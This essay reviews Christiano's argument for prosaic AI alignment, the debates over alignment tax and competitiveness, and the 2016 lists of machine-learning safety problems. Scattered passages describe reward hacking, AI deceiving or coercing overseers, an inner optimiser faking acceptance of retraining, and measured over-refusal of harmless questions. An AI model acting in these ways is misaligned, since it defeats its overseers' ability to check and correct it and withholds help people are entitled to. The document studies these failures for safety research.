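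Waiting has other advantages besides revealing which design will win. Later researchers will have better tools, the system itself to experiment on, and probably many more colleagues, since people in mainstream AI are more likely to join in as powerful AI becomes visibly closer. A large, motivated field might solve in a few years what a handful of people could not solve in twenty. Christiano himself estimates that having the AGI would make researchers several times more efficient, so "nearly as tractable" seems a generous description of working on the problem now.

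His better point is that in 2016 nobody had a plausible approach that would work for even one setting of the unknown details. Finding one would be a big accomplishment, and researchers could then ask how much it depended on those details. Large numbers of newcomers would also be much more useful if someone had already turned the worry into problems they could work on. Waiting makes more sense for tests of a particular model, which nobody can run before the model exists.

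### 4. The work would help even if AGI needs a new idea

Christiano thought that any AGI people build would probably use many of the same techniques as a prosaic AGI, so its builders would have to deal with any difficulties those techniques create for alignment. He also thought that working with a concrete model available now was one of the best ways to make progress, even for someone sure that the way people think about AI would change qualitatively at least once.

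Suppose AGI requires a fundamentally new kind of long-term memory, but a large network trained by reinforcement learning still decides how to use the memories. Much of what researchers had learned about making such a network act on its users' wishes would still apply. Much less would apply if the new idea replaced training altogether with a design derived from an explicit theory of reasoning. The premise is therefore about how much of current machine learning remains in use, and the number of new ideas is a poor measure of that.

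Someone who thinks they already know what the new ingredient is has good reason to study it directly. *My AGI threat model* focuses on a design in which the system learns a model of the world and a value function, which scores how promising a situation or thought is. It focuses on this design because human intelligence seems to work roughly this way, which would make it a realistic path to AGI when other paths are more uncertain. Neuroscientists trying to understand the brain's learning algorithms might also arrive at the same design.

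But this rival target overlaps a good deal with Christiano's. Its value function scores concepts in the system's learned model of the world, including very abstract ones, so its builders still have to work out what the system will come to value when they reward it for certain results. This is the same gap as in the example of the profit-maximising organisation. Continual learning might make the gap harder to manage, but researchers who had made progress on it for ordinary networks would not have to start again.

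Christiano was more cautious about this premise in 2019. He told AI Impacts that alignment might be a different problem for each kind of algorithm. He worked mostly on methods that search over policies (rules for choosing actions) for one that works well in practice. If AGI came from another kind of method, his solution might be "totally useless", or might share subproblems with the one people needed. He leaned towards shared subproblems because aligning expert systems, which run on explicit rules, seemed to him to involve much of the same reasoning as aligning systems that learn.

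That is some evidence, but he already knew both methods, so we can infer little from it about a method nobody has thought of. He also expected powerful AI to involve learning, even if it used other techniques too, and this is a safer basis for the premise. As of late 2026, it is hard to imagine an AGI that doesn't learn, but not hard to imagine one whose learning works very differently.

### 5. Work matters more if AI comes early, when prosaic AGI is likelier

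Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment research was perhaps ten times more important if AI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later. He also thought that early AGI was much more likely to be prosaic, because there would be less time for anyone to discover something fundamental. In a later discussion, he thought AI was reasonably likely to look fairly different within 20 years, but rather unlikely to within five.

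These two claims together mean that prosaic AGI deserves more attention than its plain probability suggests. Suppose there is a 20% chance of early AGI, and that AGI is 50% likely to be prosaic if it comes early and 10% likely if it comes late. These inputs are only for illustration. The plain probability of prosaic AGI is:

(0.2 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18

Now count each early case ten times as heavily as a late one. Prosaic cases have a weight of (10 × 0.2 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 1.08, and all cases together have a weight of (10 × 0.2) + 0.8 = 2.8. The importance-weighted share of prosaic AGI is:

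1.08 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.39

So prosaic AGI accounts for 18% of the probability but about 39% of the importance. The second figure changes little with the chance of early AGI, falling to 36% if that chance is 15% and rising to 41% if it is 25%. It depends much more on how much more likely early AGI is to be prosaic than later AGI. If AGI were equally likely to be prosaic whenever it came, the weighting would make no difference. No weighting can raise the share above 50%, which is the chance that an early AGI is prosaic.

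The factor of ten is the least well-supported number in the essay. Christiano based it on simple rules of thumb about diminishing returns, where an extra hour of work adds less the more a field has already done. Suppose the benefit of research grows with the logarithm of total hours worked, so the value of one more hour is inversely proportional to that total. A factor of ten then requires the field to do ten times as much work before a late arrival of AGI as before an early one. If early means 15 years, late means 40, and the field stays the same size, the ratio is only about 2.7. If the field grows by 10% a year, the ratio is about 14, so ten was a reasonable guess for a tiny field that seemed likely to grow.

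The value of an extra hour of research doesn't depend only on diminishing returns, though. If a solution takes 20 years and AGI comes in ten, an extra hour may achieve nothing, however few people are working. In that case, research would matter only if a partial solution were useful or if the research showed people that they needed to slow down. Someone worried about this might use a factor of three instead of ten, which reduces the importance-weighted share in the example to about 27%. That is still well above 18%, so a weaker form of the premise holds.

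Christiano thought the possibility of AI arriving fairly early should have a large influence on what people work on, even if it was less likely than not. He told Filan in 2021 that there was a 5–10% chance that within ten years AI could do most of what humans do, much faster, with about a 25% chance within 20 years and about 50% within 40. About five of the 15 years he marked out in November 2016 remain, and rapid progress since then has made an early arrival more likely than it looked when he wrote.

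### 6. Doubts about feasibility do not defeat the case

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that nobody could align a prosaic AGI without first understanding intelligence much more deeply. Christiano replied that "problem X can't be solved" is very hard to establish, because it requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has invented, and a single working method would disprove it. He compared it to the claim that nobody can break into a particular computer system, which experts are rightly slow to make. No argument against prosaic alignment came close to the rigour such a claim would need.

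The reply works against a claim of impossibility, but critics can make a weaker claim. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the feasibility of prosaic AGI alignment*, one reader doubted that Yudkowsky had called the problem borderline impossible and wondered whether the argument was only that people couldn't solve it at present because they lacked the necessary understanding. Someone can believe that a solution exists and still think that existing methods won't lead anyone to it before AGI arrives. Critics can make that forecast without surveying every possible method.

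Christiano answered the modest claim partly with a view about research in general. He told AI Impacts that clearly stated algorithmic problems tend to be either provably impossible or soluble with a reasonable amount of work, often within a year and usually within ten or a hundred years. Few stay wide open after society has spent a decade on them. Factoring large numbers is an exception, since mathematicians have been improving at it gradually for a very long time. He therefore inferred little from early failures, and gave at least a one-in-three chance that people would solve alignment on paper in advance. He thought MIRI put that chance close to zero.

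It is unclear whether alignment is a clean problem, meaning one that can be stated exactly. Factoring a number has an exact definition, but there is no agreed exact definition of "do what people want." Christiano accepted that messy problems are more likely to take a lot of work, and suspected that if alignment is really hard, it will be because all the clean versions are impossible. In that case, researchers might never find a solution or prove that none exists. They would have many partial measures without knowing whether they were enough.

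This matters for the last step of his argument, that a discovery of infeasibility would be valuable too. If people learned that nobody could align prosaic AGI, they would know that they couldn't catch up quickly after building it and would have to rely on coordination to avoid a catastrophe. Christiano thought AI researchers would probably need very strong evidence before they seriously considered another way of building AI. He later said that learning that no method works perfectly at every level of ability would not be so damning, because imperfect methods might still work almost all of the time. But he would become nearly as pessimistic as MIRI if the problem were insoluble and nobody could ever explain why any better than MIRI already had.

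Events in 2026 suggest that people may call for coordination without a proof. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a statement whose signatories include researchers at the leading companies. The signatories agreed on little beyond the need to prepare. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools for pacing research should take, and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Christiano was probably too pessimistic about what it takes to get people to discuss coordination. He may still be right that a binding agreement needs stronger evidence, since people who signed for such different reasons could easily disagree about what to give up.

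### If AGI cannot be prosaic

If the true chance of prosaic AGI is somewhat below 10%, premise 1 is false, but the argument could still hold because of the weighting in premise 5. Suppose again that early AGI has a 20% chance, but that AGI is only 20% likely to be prosaic if it comes early and 1.25% likely if it comes late. The unweighted probability of prosaic AGI is then 5%, but its importance-weighted share is still about 15%. That could justify some effort if almost nobody in the field were working on the problem.

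Most of the argument fails if prosaic AGI is impossible. It might still be true that nobody would know how to align such a system (premise 2) and that researchers could make progress on the problem today (premise 3), but they would be preparing for a system that will never exist. The early arrival of AGI would still make research more urgent, but it would no longer favour studying prosaic AGI, which would have no chance of arriving early. Proving that no alignment method can work would still be hard (premise 6), but such a proof would give nobody a reason to coordinate if the system could not be built anyway.

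Only premise 4 would then support the research directly. If AGI needed one new idea and otherwise consisted of large trained networks, prosaic alignment might still be one of the most useful things to study. If AGI had little in common with existing methods, someone choosing a project in 2016 would have done better to look for principles that apply to any intelligent system, as MIRI was doing.

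## What a solution must achieve: aligned systems that stay competitive

If companies can reach AGI by scaling up ordinary machine learning, some of them will probably do so whether or not anyone knows how to align the result. A safe design that needs ten times the computing power, or arrives five years late, would make little difference unless its supporters could get everyone else to wait. Alignment researchers are a small minority within AI, so they are unlikely to invent a separate technology that outperforms the mainstream one. Christiano therefore wanted to make aligned versions of whatever systems turned out to work best. An aligned system is competitive if it is nearly as efficient as any unaligned system people could build. The alignment tax is how far an aligned system falls short of the best unaligned alternative, whether in money, delay or performance.

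### From the steering problem to scalable control

Christiano proposed a version of this standard two years before his essay on prosaic AI. In *The Steering Problem* (2014), he imagines programmers with a black box that matches a person, Hugh, at some clearly defined ability, such as answering yes-or-no questions or learning to collect reward. Their task is to write a program that uses the box and is as useful as Hugh would be if he wanted to help.

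The program is useful enough if people can efficiently convert any project that relies on Hugh into one that relies on the program, without much more time, computation or human labour. Better boxes should also lead to better programs. Ideally, these programs would serve their owners' interests and be nearly as effective as the best goal-directed systems anyone could build from the same boxes.

Christiano's example is an AI that runs an academic conference. Nobody can easily write down everything that makes a conference good. An AI that imitates successful organisers will never do better than they do. If it instead maximises the participants' measured satisfaction, a thorough evaluation will make the conference much more expensive, and a superficial one will produce a conference that is good only on superficial measures. But programmers could probably use the same AI abilities to build a company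 that very effectively maximised its own growth, because growth is easy to define.

In *Scalable AI control* (2015), Christiano set out to minimise the gap between how well AI can serve human values and how well it can pursue other goals. He now started from existing techniques instead of imaginary boxes, whose abilities might not match those that AI developers would really produce. He called a control method scalable if it would keep working as AI improved, without constantly needing new ideas.

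Two methods that fail this test show what he meant. One is to give users a button to reward an AI whenever it completes a task. A world-class party planner trained this way would learn to produce plans that look good to the user, and a more capable one might deceive or threaten the user to get more reward. The other is to train a self-driving car to copy an expert driver. Even if this worked and the car never did anything its owner disliked, it would also copy the human delay of several hundred milliseconds before braking, so it wouldn't be competitive with cars that other people had trained to drive as well as possible.

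Christiano thought an alignment method would be great even if it made future AI 1% harder to deploy, or took a constant amount of work to apply to new problems. He objected to methods that depended on unknown future insights, or on work that was large compared with all AI research. He didn't expect disaster if nobody met this standard. In 2015 he guessed that people would be good at building AI that did what they wanted by the time they could build AI that did anything. He compared himself to a safety engineer at a car company, who keeps looking for improvements even if next year's model will probably have all the reasonable precautions.

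In *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides that reuses the essay's title, Christiano (2017) wrote that if researchers failed, developers would have an incentive to skimp on alignment and unaligned AI would gain influence. Society would then face a legal and political problem, which would be harder the further researchers had fallen short. Partial success is therefore valuable, because a government could probably enforce a safety rule that raised costs by 5% much more easily than one that raised them fivefold.

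In a later talk, *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) called this disadvantage the alignment tax. He said it could be reduced either by designing algorithms that are easier to align or by finding ways to turn existing algorithms into aligned ones. The second approach is closer to his 2016 proposal because it leaves the choice of algorithm to whoever is best at building capable AI.

### The recipe

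Christiano stated the goal most precisely in an online exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent critic of alignment proposals. He first told Dai that he wanted a way to transform any AI into an aligned one with a constant amount of work. Dai asked what the work was constant relative to, and said that, taken literally, such a transformation obviously didn't exist.

Christiano agreed that "constant" was too strong. He asked Dai to consider a research programme that might produce powerful AI, in which people search for better model classes (kinds of network), find better optimisation algorithms, and run them on more and more hardware. He wanted a general recipe for turning these products into a benign AI that is competitive with whatever the programme itself would produce. Ideally, the extra effort and cost would grow sublinearly, or more slowly than the effort people put into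 the programme.

Suppose the resources a programme needs grow from 100 to 10,000 units. The table compares three recipes. One needs the square root of the programme's total, one needs a tenth of it, and one always needs 1,000 units.

| Cost of the programme | Square-root recipe | Proportional recipe | Fixed-cost recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 1,000 (1,000%) |
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |

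The square-root recipe takes a smaller share as AI research grows, so developers have less and less reason to skip it, while the proportional recipe always takes 10%. The fixed-cost recipe is also sublinear, but it would be too expensive for the smaller programme. Sublinear growth therefore isn't enough if systems become dangerous while the programme is still small. Running costs matter too. If people had to check one in ten of an AI's decisions, the cost of checking would grow with use, however cheap the research had been.

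"Benign" is also a weaker requirement than it may sound. Christiano called an AI "malign" if it actively optimises for something bad, and benign if it doesn't, so a benign AI could still cause a catastrophe through incompetence. He thought a powerful benign AI might help its users in a conflict with other AI systems, but that being benign would not be enough to protect those users.

### Searching for a solution or an obstruction

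Christiano didn't know whether such a recipe existed. He suspected one was possible for some research programmes and demonstrably impossible for others. He worked by proposing the most obvious solution, looking for a reason why it and everything similar must fail, and using that reason to choose the next proposal. His candidate at the time was an early form of iterated amplification, in which a human and AI assistants together train a stronger AI. He expected to find either a recipe or an obstruction because he thought technical problems usually turn out to be either solvable or impossible for a clear reason.

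Machine learning has a good example of an obstruction. Suppose someone trains a network to recognise animals in daytime photographs. Statistical theory can guarantee how well it will do on new daytime photographs from the same source, but not on photographs taken at night. Two networks may give the same answers for every daytime photograph but different answers for the night ones, and nothing in the training data shows which network is right. Researchers who know this can stop looking for a cleverer way to get the guarantee, because they need some night photographs or an extra assumption about how day and night are related.

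Researchers apply the method to alignment by asking why an unaligned system is capable and then trying to build an aligned one that is capable for the same reason. If gradient descent found weights that score well on some measure of competence, they look for a measure that covers both competence and alignment, and run gradient descent on that. If they can't find one, they try to explain why.

Christiano was already worried that an AI might model how a person judges translations and then search for the translation that the model rates highest. Such a system gets its ability from the search, and it is hard to see how to build an equally good translator without it. Christiano told Dai that this could well be an insurmountable obstacle to his own most ambitious goal.

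Christiano thought, as in his essay, that a negative result would still be useful because it could convince people to treat the research programme in question with care. Taylor was somewhat optimistic about his approach, but thought that if it failed, it would probably be because finding one good AI system is far easier than finding an aligned counterpart for every unaligned one. In that case, researchers could prove that one design has no competitive aligned version without learning whether a safe design of a different kind could match it.

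### Dai's objections

Dai thought Christiano was too optimistic about competitiveness, even though Christiano set a lower bar than MIRI. As Dai understood it, MIRI wanted aligned AI to beat unaligned AI, so that it could stop its rivals from improving themselves explosively. Christiano only wanted aligned AI to match unaligned AI.

Dai objected that recipes might not combine. If researchers had one recipe for technique A and another for technique B, someone could still use A and B together to build an unaligned AI more efficient than any aligned AI the two recipes could produce. Dai concluded that Christiano had to treat the entire world as one research programme. Christiano replied that he would get A working, then B, then the combination, and would choose which combinations to study by guessing which ones people would deploy. He expected some interactions to cause new problems, and thought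 the plan had little chance without new abstractions that applied to many techniques at once. Ten techniques make 45 pairs, so he was right not to rely on handling each pair separately. But Dai's objection matters less if leading developers all use similar combinations.

Dai also expected aligned systems to carry more overhead for many miscellaneous reasons. They would be more complicated, and so harder to design, maintain and secure. A system with a human controller at its core, or a complicated process for working out what people value, gives an attacker more to target than a system with one simple goal. Its developers would also have to preserve its alignment through every revision. Christiano replied that he hoped for a sublinear amount of extra work and had never expected to avoid it entirely. This addresses the claim that the overhead can't be zero, but it doesn't show that all these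 small additions total less than 10%, or that they shrink as a share of the whole, and neither man had any measurements.

If alignment makes systems less competitive in messy ways, there may be no fundamental obstruction to find. Dai thought that efficient aligned AI was almost certainly possible, so nobody would find a fundamental reason why people can't build it. At best, a proof would rule out a tiny part of the design space, and anyone who needed convincing would assume that some other approach would work. Christiano replied that it would be enough for people to agree that a particular programme was dangerous, because they could then switch to another, or continue and accept that they needed other safeguards.

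Christiano has the stronger argument here if his premise about prosaic AGI is right. A proof about large networks trained by gradient descent would cover very little of the space of possible minds, but it might cover every system that companies are seriously trying to build. Dai makes a strong case that such a proof may never come, and that researchers could be left with many moderate disadvantages of aligned systems that nobody can eliminate. He recommended pursuing other ways to reduce the risk at the same time. Christiano largely agreed, and named improvements to human thinking and to institutions as candidates.

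### Kokotajlo's dilemma

Daniel Kokotajlo raised a more practical difficulty in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019). He conjectured that the most capable AI would come from the best algorithms, trained on the best objectives in the best environments, and that a system missing any of these would be much less competitive. An alignment scheme usually replaces the objective and the environment, so if he is right, it risks making the system much less competitive.

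In his example, the best known route to general intelligence is to evolve large neural networks in a varied collection of video games. The resulting systems reach the level of a dog, then a chimpanzee two years later, then a person with an IQ of 80. Someone who wants to align AI through debate could train a network from scratch to win debates, but it would miss everything the games teach and would probably be worse at finding the truth. Or she could train it on the games first and then retrain it to debate. By then it may be an inner optimiser with its own goals, which it may keep while pretending to accept the new training. A competitive scheme would therefore deliberately create a misaligned system and then have to repair it.

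Kokotajlo also distinguished two ways for safe AI to be uncompetitive. It may be available at the same time as unsafe AI but cost much more, or it may eventually cost the same but arrive too late. He worried more about lateness. If a safe version arrives two years after the unsafe one, it can't reduce the danger during those two years, however low its price.

Christiano replied that he normally imagined training an agent and a question-answerer together, with every update to the weights affecting both. The question-answerer should always know everything the agent knows, so people can use its answers to judge what the agent is doing. Christiano thought a question-answerer added afterwards would have trouble because it couldn't use the patterns the agent had learned from its main task, and would therefore be less intelligent than the agent it was supposed to explain.

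Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, would have been nearly as good if its developers had simultaneously trained it to answer questions. Christiano split this into two empirical questions. The first was whether a network that plays StarCraft and answers questions about what it already knows could be only slightly larger than one that just plays. The second was whether training could find such a network in only slightly more time. He thought the answer was reasonably likely to be yes for the first and probably yes for the second.

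Kokotajlo still doubted that adding tasks from a different field to a training process like AlphaStar's would work. A commenter pointed out that the questions would be about StarCraft, so they would draw on many of the same concepts, and guessed that even unrelated tasks would slow training by less than a factor of ten. But for a company in a race, even a twofold slowdown could be decisive.

Joint training removes the problem of starting too late, but it doesn't guarantee an honest question-answerer, because training could reward answers that people believe, including false ones they can't check. Another commenter objected that finding a scheme that does its job and stays competitive may be as hard as alignment itself, which seems right. Christiano's reply refutes the claim that developers have only two options, but most of the work remains to be done.

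### How current practice compares

Most production systems still leave alignment until after pre-training on text prediction, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026). Kokotajlo warned about this order, but the first stage produces a text predictor, not an agent trained to win games. He conceded in 2019 that his dilemma wouldn't arise if the best systems were not agents. A later update in the discussion, apparently his own, says that pre-trained models probably aren't agents in practice, and that he should have doubted this less.

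The update covers only pre-training. If a developer first uses reinforcement learning to make a model good at long tasks and works on alignment only afterwards, the dilemma returns. Mixing the two kinds of training would be closer to what Christiano proposed.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of starting alignment earlier, during pretraining. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For one model, about 1% of the training data was synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well. When given questions with one aligned and one misaligned answer, the model trained without these documents chose the misaligned answer 45% of the time, and the model trained with them did so 9% of the time. On questions for which the researchers had written no documents,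 the figures were 40% and 6%.

The difference remained after both models received the same further training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, against 9% for the altered one. Starting early mattered less than Kokotajlo's argument might suggest. After the later training and without that prompt, a model that had seen the documents throughout pre-training chose the misaligned answer 13.2% of the time, against 15.2% for one that had seen them only in an extra billion tokens at the end. A developer could therefore add this step to an existing model using less than 0.2% more training text.

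The ordinary model averaged 49% on seven tests of ability, the model that saw the documents throughout training averaged 45%, and the ones that saw them late in training averaged 47%. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal tax, but they couldn't afford to repeat the training runs to see how much of the difference was chance. Their questions also had only two answers, and the models were far too weak to carry out a deception. Two to four points is a small loss in exchange for better answers to such questions, but nobody knows whether the same documents would align a system that could plan against its developers.

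Sam and colleagues tested when to introduce rewritten harmful material and examples of refusals, using smaller models with 1.7 billion weights. They introduced this material at the start of pre-training, or after 20% or 60% of it, and used only safe text until then. They trained a fourth model on safe text alone. The model with the earliest start had the best average on ability tests, at 37.2%, and the others scored between 35.6% and 36.7%. Starting early therefore didn't visibly reduce ability, but all four models had some kind of safety treatment, so the comparison doesn't show how an ordinary model would have done. The best starting time for safety varied. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% or 60% often worked best, but starting immediately was better when the researchers used a search that discards continuations likely to be harmful.

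### What the measured taxes leave out

Papers from 2025 and 2026 often define the alignment tax more narrowly than Christiano did. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses a simple subtraction:

alignment tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

Suppose a model scores 60 before safety training and 59 after it. By this definition, the tax is 1 point. If a rival spent the same total budget entirely on capability and scored 65, Christiano's comparison would give a gap of 6 points. A difference in test scores also doesn't show how hard it would be to close the gap. The tax would be small if a developer could recover the lost point with 1% more computation, but large if that required doubling the computation.

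Researchers don't agree that a loss is inevitable, even in the narrow sense. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as inevitable. It cites an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets, and the dataset that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, warns that studies of the tax measure different things, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that one must reduce the other. This is the more cautious reading, since results from two datasets can't show that every method has the same trade-off.

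Christiano's recipe depends on how the tax changes as AI grows, and there is little evidence about that. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports how often language models refuse questions about the cultures of 16 countries. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of harmless ones, a difference of 11.5 percentage points. Some refused even though their internal probabilities matched human data, so the training had suppressed knowledge they still had. The difference had no clear relationship with size across 17 models, though that is too few to rule out a moderate trend. In two model families, it rose with each further stage of training, including reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Refusals are only one part of the tax, but if the other parts followed the same pattern, the tax would fit the proportional recipe better than the square-root one.

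## Two lists of machine-learning safety problems from 2016

Researchers can't use competitiveness, which is a condition on solutions, to decide what to work on first. In the summer of 2016, two groups published lists of problems for people who wanted to study safety in machine-learning terms. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described five problems they thought were ready for experiments. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, published in July, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues set out in full the eight problems that MIRI had announced in May.

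Christiano influenced both lists directly, though he didn't publish his argument for prosaic alignment until November, five months after *Concrete Problems*. He co-wrote that paper with five others, and its discussion of oversight draws heavily on an essay from his blog. Taylor and colleagues credit him with a strong influence on two of their eight problems, informed oversight and robust human imitation.

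### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues were concerned with accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Designers may give a system the wrong objective, or choose the right one but find it impractical to check often whether the system is meeting it. Even with a good objective, a system may do harm while learning, or in situations its training didn't cover. The paper uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems of these kinds.

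The first is avoiding negative side effects. Suppose the designers reward the robot for moving a box across a room, and there is a vase in the way. The reward takes no account of the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over if that is quicker. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they can't list everything a robot might damage. A more general approach is to penalise change:

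score = reward for the task − penalty weight × difference between the room now and the room at the start

With this rule, if someone hangs up a picture, the robot gains by taking it down. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. But standing still can also cause harm, for example when the robot is carrying something heavy.

Another idea is to limit the robot's influence, using a measure called empowerment. Roughly, this is the amount of information that an agent's choice of actions can carry about what happens next. An agent with a key has more empowerment than an agent locked in a small room. But the measure can miss large effects. A button that cuts off power to a million homes adds just one bit, because the agent can only press it or not. For a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues suggested a toy world in which an agent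 has to move a block past many vases. The vases would be in different places each time, and nobody would tell the agent to avoid them.

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. If a cleaning robot gets a reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it gets a reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. If the designers notice that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and reward the robot for using it, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

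The proposed experiment starts from an existing toy environment called the delusion box, where an agent can distort its own perceptions so that it seems to be doing well. Amodei and colleagues wanted environments where such opportunities arise naturally, such as a detailed physics simulation in which an agent might alter the light that reaches its sensors. Researchers could then look for learning methods that lead agents to pursue the real goal anyway.

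Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system when good feedback is hard to provide often. Ideally, the robot would leave the office in a state that its user would still like after inspecting it for several hours. Nobody can inspect the office that thoroughly after every attempt, so the robot has to learn mostly from signs that are easier to check, such as visible dirt. A simple experiment would give an agent its reward on a random 10% of its attempts at balancing a pole, and test whether it learned nearly as fast as it does when rewarded on every attempt. A harder version would use Atari games, where the agent would receive only a few real rewards and would have to work out that the score on the screen predicts them.

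Safe exploration is about what a system does while it is still learning. The robot should try different ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers can give a robot helicopter a fixed rule for avoiding the ground because they know what a crash looks like, but they can't foresee every way a system that runs a power grid might fail. Amodei and colleagues proposed a set of toy environments with many different hazards that a careful agent could predict.

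The last problem is robustness to distributional shift, a difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets in use. A robot that learned its job in a factory might use dangerously harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash someone's pet with soap. The suggested experiment was to train a speech recogniser on a standard set of recordings and test it on noisy and accented speech. Its confidence would have to be accurate even if it transcribed this speech poorly, so about 70% of the answers it was 70% confident in should be right.

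### MIRI's eight problems

Taylor and colleagues asked the following questions:

1. Inductive ambiguity identification: how can a system notice that its training examples leave a question open, and ask a person?
2. Robust human imitation: how can a system learn to do a difficult task as a particular person would do it?
3. Informed oversight: how can a system learn to act in ways that help an overseer judge its work accurately?
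4. Generalizable environmental goals: how can a system pursue a state of the world instead of a reading on its sensors?
5. Conservative concepts: how can a system that has learned what a screwdriver is avoid making bizarre objects that technically qualify?
6. Impact measures: what penalty would make a system reach its goal without large side effects?
7. Mild optimisation: how can a system stop once it has done a job well enough?
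8. Averting instrumental incentives: how can designers remove a system's reasons to deceive its operators or compete with them for resources?

They wanted guarantees that would seem extreme in ordinary machine learning, such as no significant mistakes after a certain period. Li, Littman and Walsh had shown in 2008 that this was possible in simple cases, using a framework called KWIK ("knows what it knows"). The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples so far. It labels a new example only if all those hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks a human.

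In a talk that appeared as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor gave the example of a classifier that has learned about cats from pictures of house cats and dogs. Wild cats may be cats under one hypothesis but not under another, so the classifier should ask. In the simplest case, each answer rules out at least one hypothesis. A learner that starts with ten hypotheses therefore asks at most nine questions, and it never makes a mistake if one of the ten is correct.

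A large neural network can represent far too many hypotheses to eliminate one at a time. The real world is also too complicated for any of a learner's hypotheses to be exactly right, and if none is, the surviving hypotheses may all agree on a wrong answer. Taylor was trying to relax the requirement that one hypothesis be exactly right, but researchers were still far from a guarantee for the networks then in use.

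### The same worries in different words

Four of the problems in *Concrete Problems* have at least a rough counterpart on MIRI's list. Safe exploration doesn't.

Side effects and impact measures are the closest match, since both groups looked for a general penalty on unnecessary change. Amodei and colleagues focused mostly on the baseline for measuring change, while Taylor and colleagues focused more on changes that people want. Suppose someone asks a system to build a house for a homeless family. It shouldn't take materials from the neighbours' houses, but the family should be able to move in, which may improve their lives for years. A penalty on all change would count this benefit against the system, which might therefore build the house and keep the family out. Taylor and colleagues suggested exempting the effects of the finished house from the penalty. They noted that this would also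 exempt some bad effects, such as the later collapse of a poorly designed house.

The papers differ more about oversight. In August 2016 Amodei discussed his list with Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, in a conversation that Ariel Conn published as *Transcript* (2016). Amodei said that a cleaning robot can't ask its owner about every object it finds, but might learn to throw away yesterday's concert ticket and keep tomorrow's. The owner knows which ticket is valuable, so the only difficulty is how often the robot can ask.

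Taylor and colleagues considered cases in which the human doesn't know whether a system has cheated. If a system writes a novel by disguising passages from an older book, a reader might recognise the copying if she compared the two, but she would have to find the older book first. Even a system less intelligent than the reader could get away with this. Christiano had suggested training the system to submit a report with each novel, listing the books it drew on. But nobody knew what such reports should contain in general, because designers may not think of every way a system could cheat.

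More human feedback would therefore help with scalable oversight but might do little for informed oversight. Amodei and colleagues recognised that a system might hide its messes or coerce the person who controls its reward, but none of their proposed experiments involved an agent that misleads a human.

Taylor and colleagues regarded robustness to distributional shift and inductive ambiguity identification as the same technical challenge, but they set a higher standard than Amodei's group did. Amodei's group would have counted a speech recogniser as a success if it could detect when it was likely to be wrong. Taylor's group thought even a guarantee of being right 95% of the time was inadequate, because a single error could be very harmful.

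The two groups also had different time horizons in mind when they discussed reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues listed practical defences, such as capping the reward, combining several rewards, or deliberately leaving weaknesses as trip wires that expose an agent when it exploits them. They acknowledged that a capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it. Taylor and colleagues thought reward hacking came from a failure to give systems goals about the world itself. In their example, a system has to put food in a room, and a camera, a scale and a person with a button check its work. A convincing fake sandwich of the right weight would pass all three checks. Better sensors would make the trick harder, but Taylor and colleagues doubted that designers could keep ahead of a highly capable system by improving them.

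Mild optimisation has no counterpart in *Concrete Problems*. Giving a system a modest target, such as a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paper clips, might not restrain it. A plan to make as many paper clips as physically possible also meets that target, and it might be the first plan the system considers. This is hardly a concern with a weak system, which can't carry out the extreme plan.

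### Whether the lists depended on prosaic AGI

Amodei and colleagues said they studied practical problems in modern machine learning because they expected the work to help with "a broad variety of potential risks", both short-term and long-term. The short-term risks are a reason to do the work whether or not AGI ever arrives, since companies that let learning systems control industrial machinery should try to prevent accidents.

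The long-term part requires some connection between current and future systems, but a weaker one than Christiano's premise. Current systems only have to be informative about future ones. Bensinger later distinguished this claim from the forecast that AGI will descend from current techniques. Amodei and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning and supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) were not the only possible paradigms, and that they expected similar issues in other kinds of AI.

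This is truer of some problems than others. Side effects and reward hacking come from a badly chosen objective, so they would occur even with perfect learning and unlimited data. A robot that planned its route with hand-written rules would also break the vase if its objective covered only the box. Overconfidence on unfamiliar speech is much more closely tied to systems that learn from examples. Someone who thought AGI would need a fundamental discovery could still have endorsed most of the list if she expected some of the lessons to carry over.

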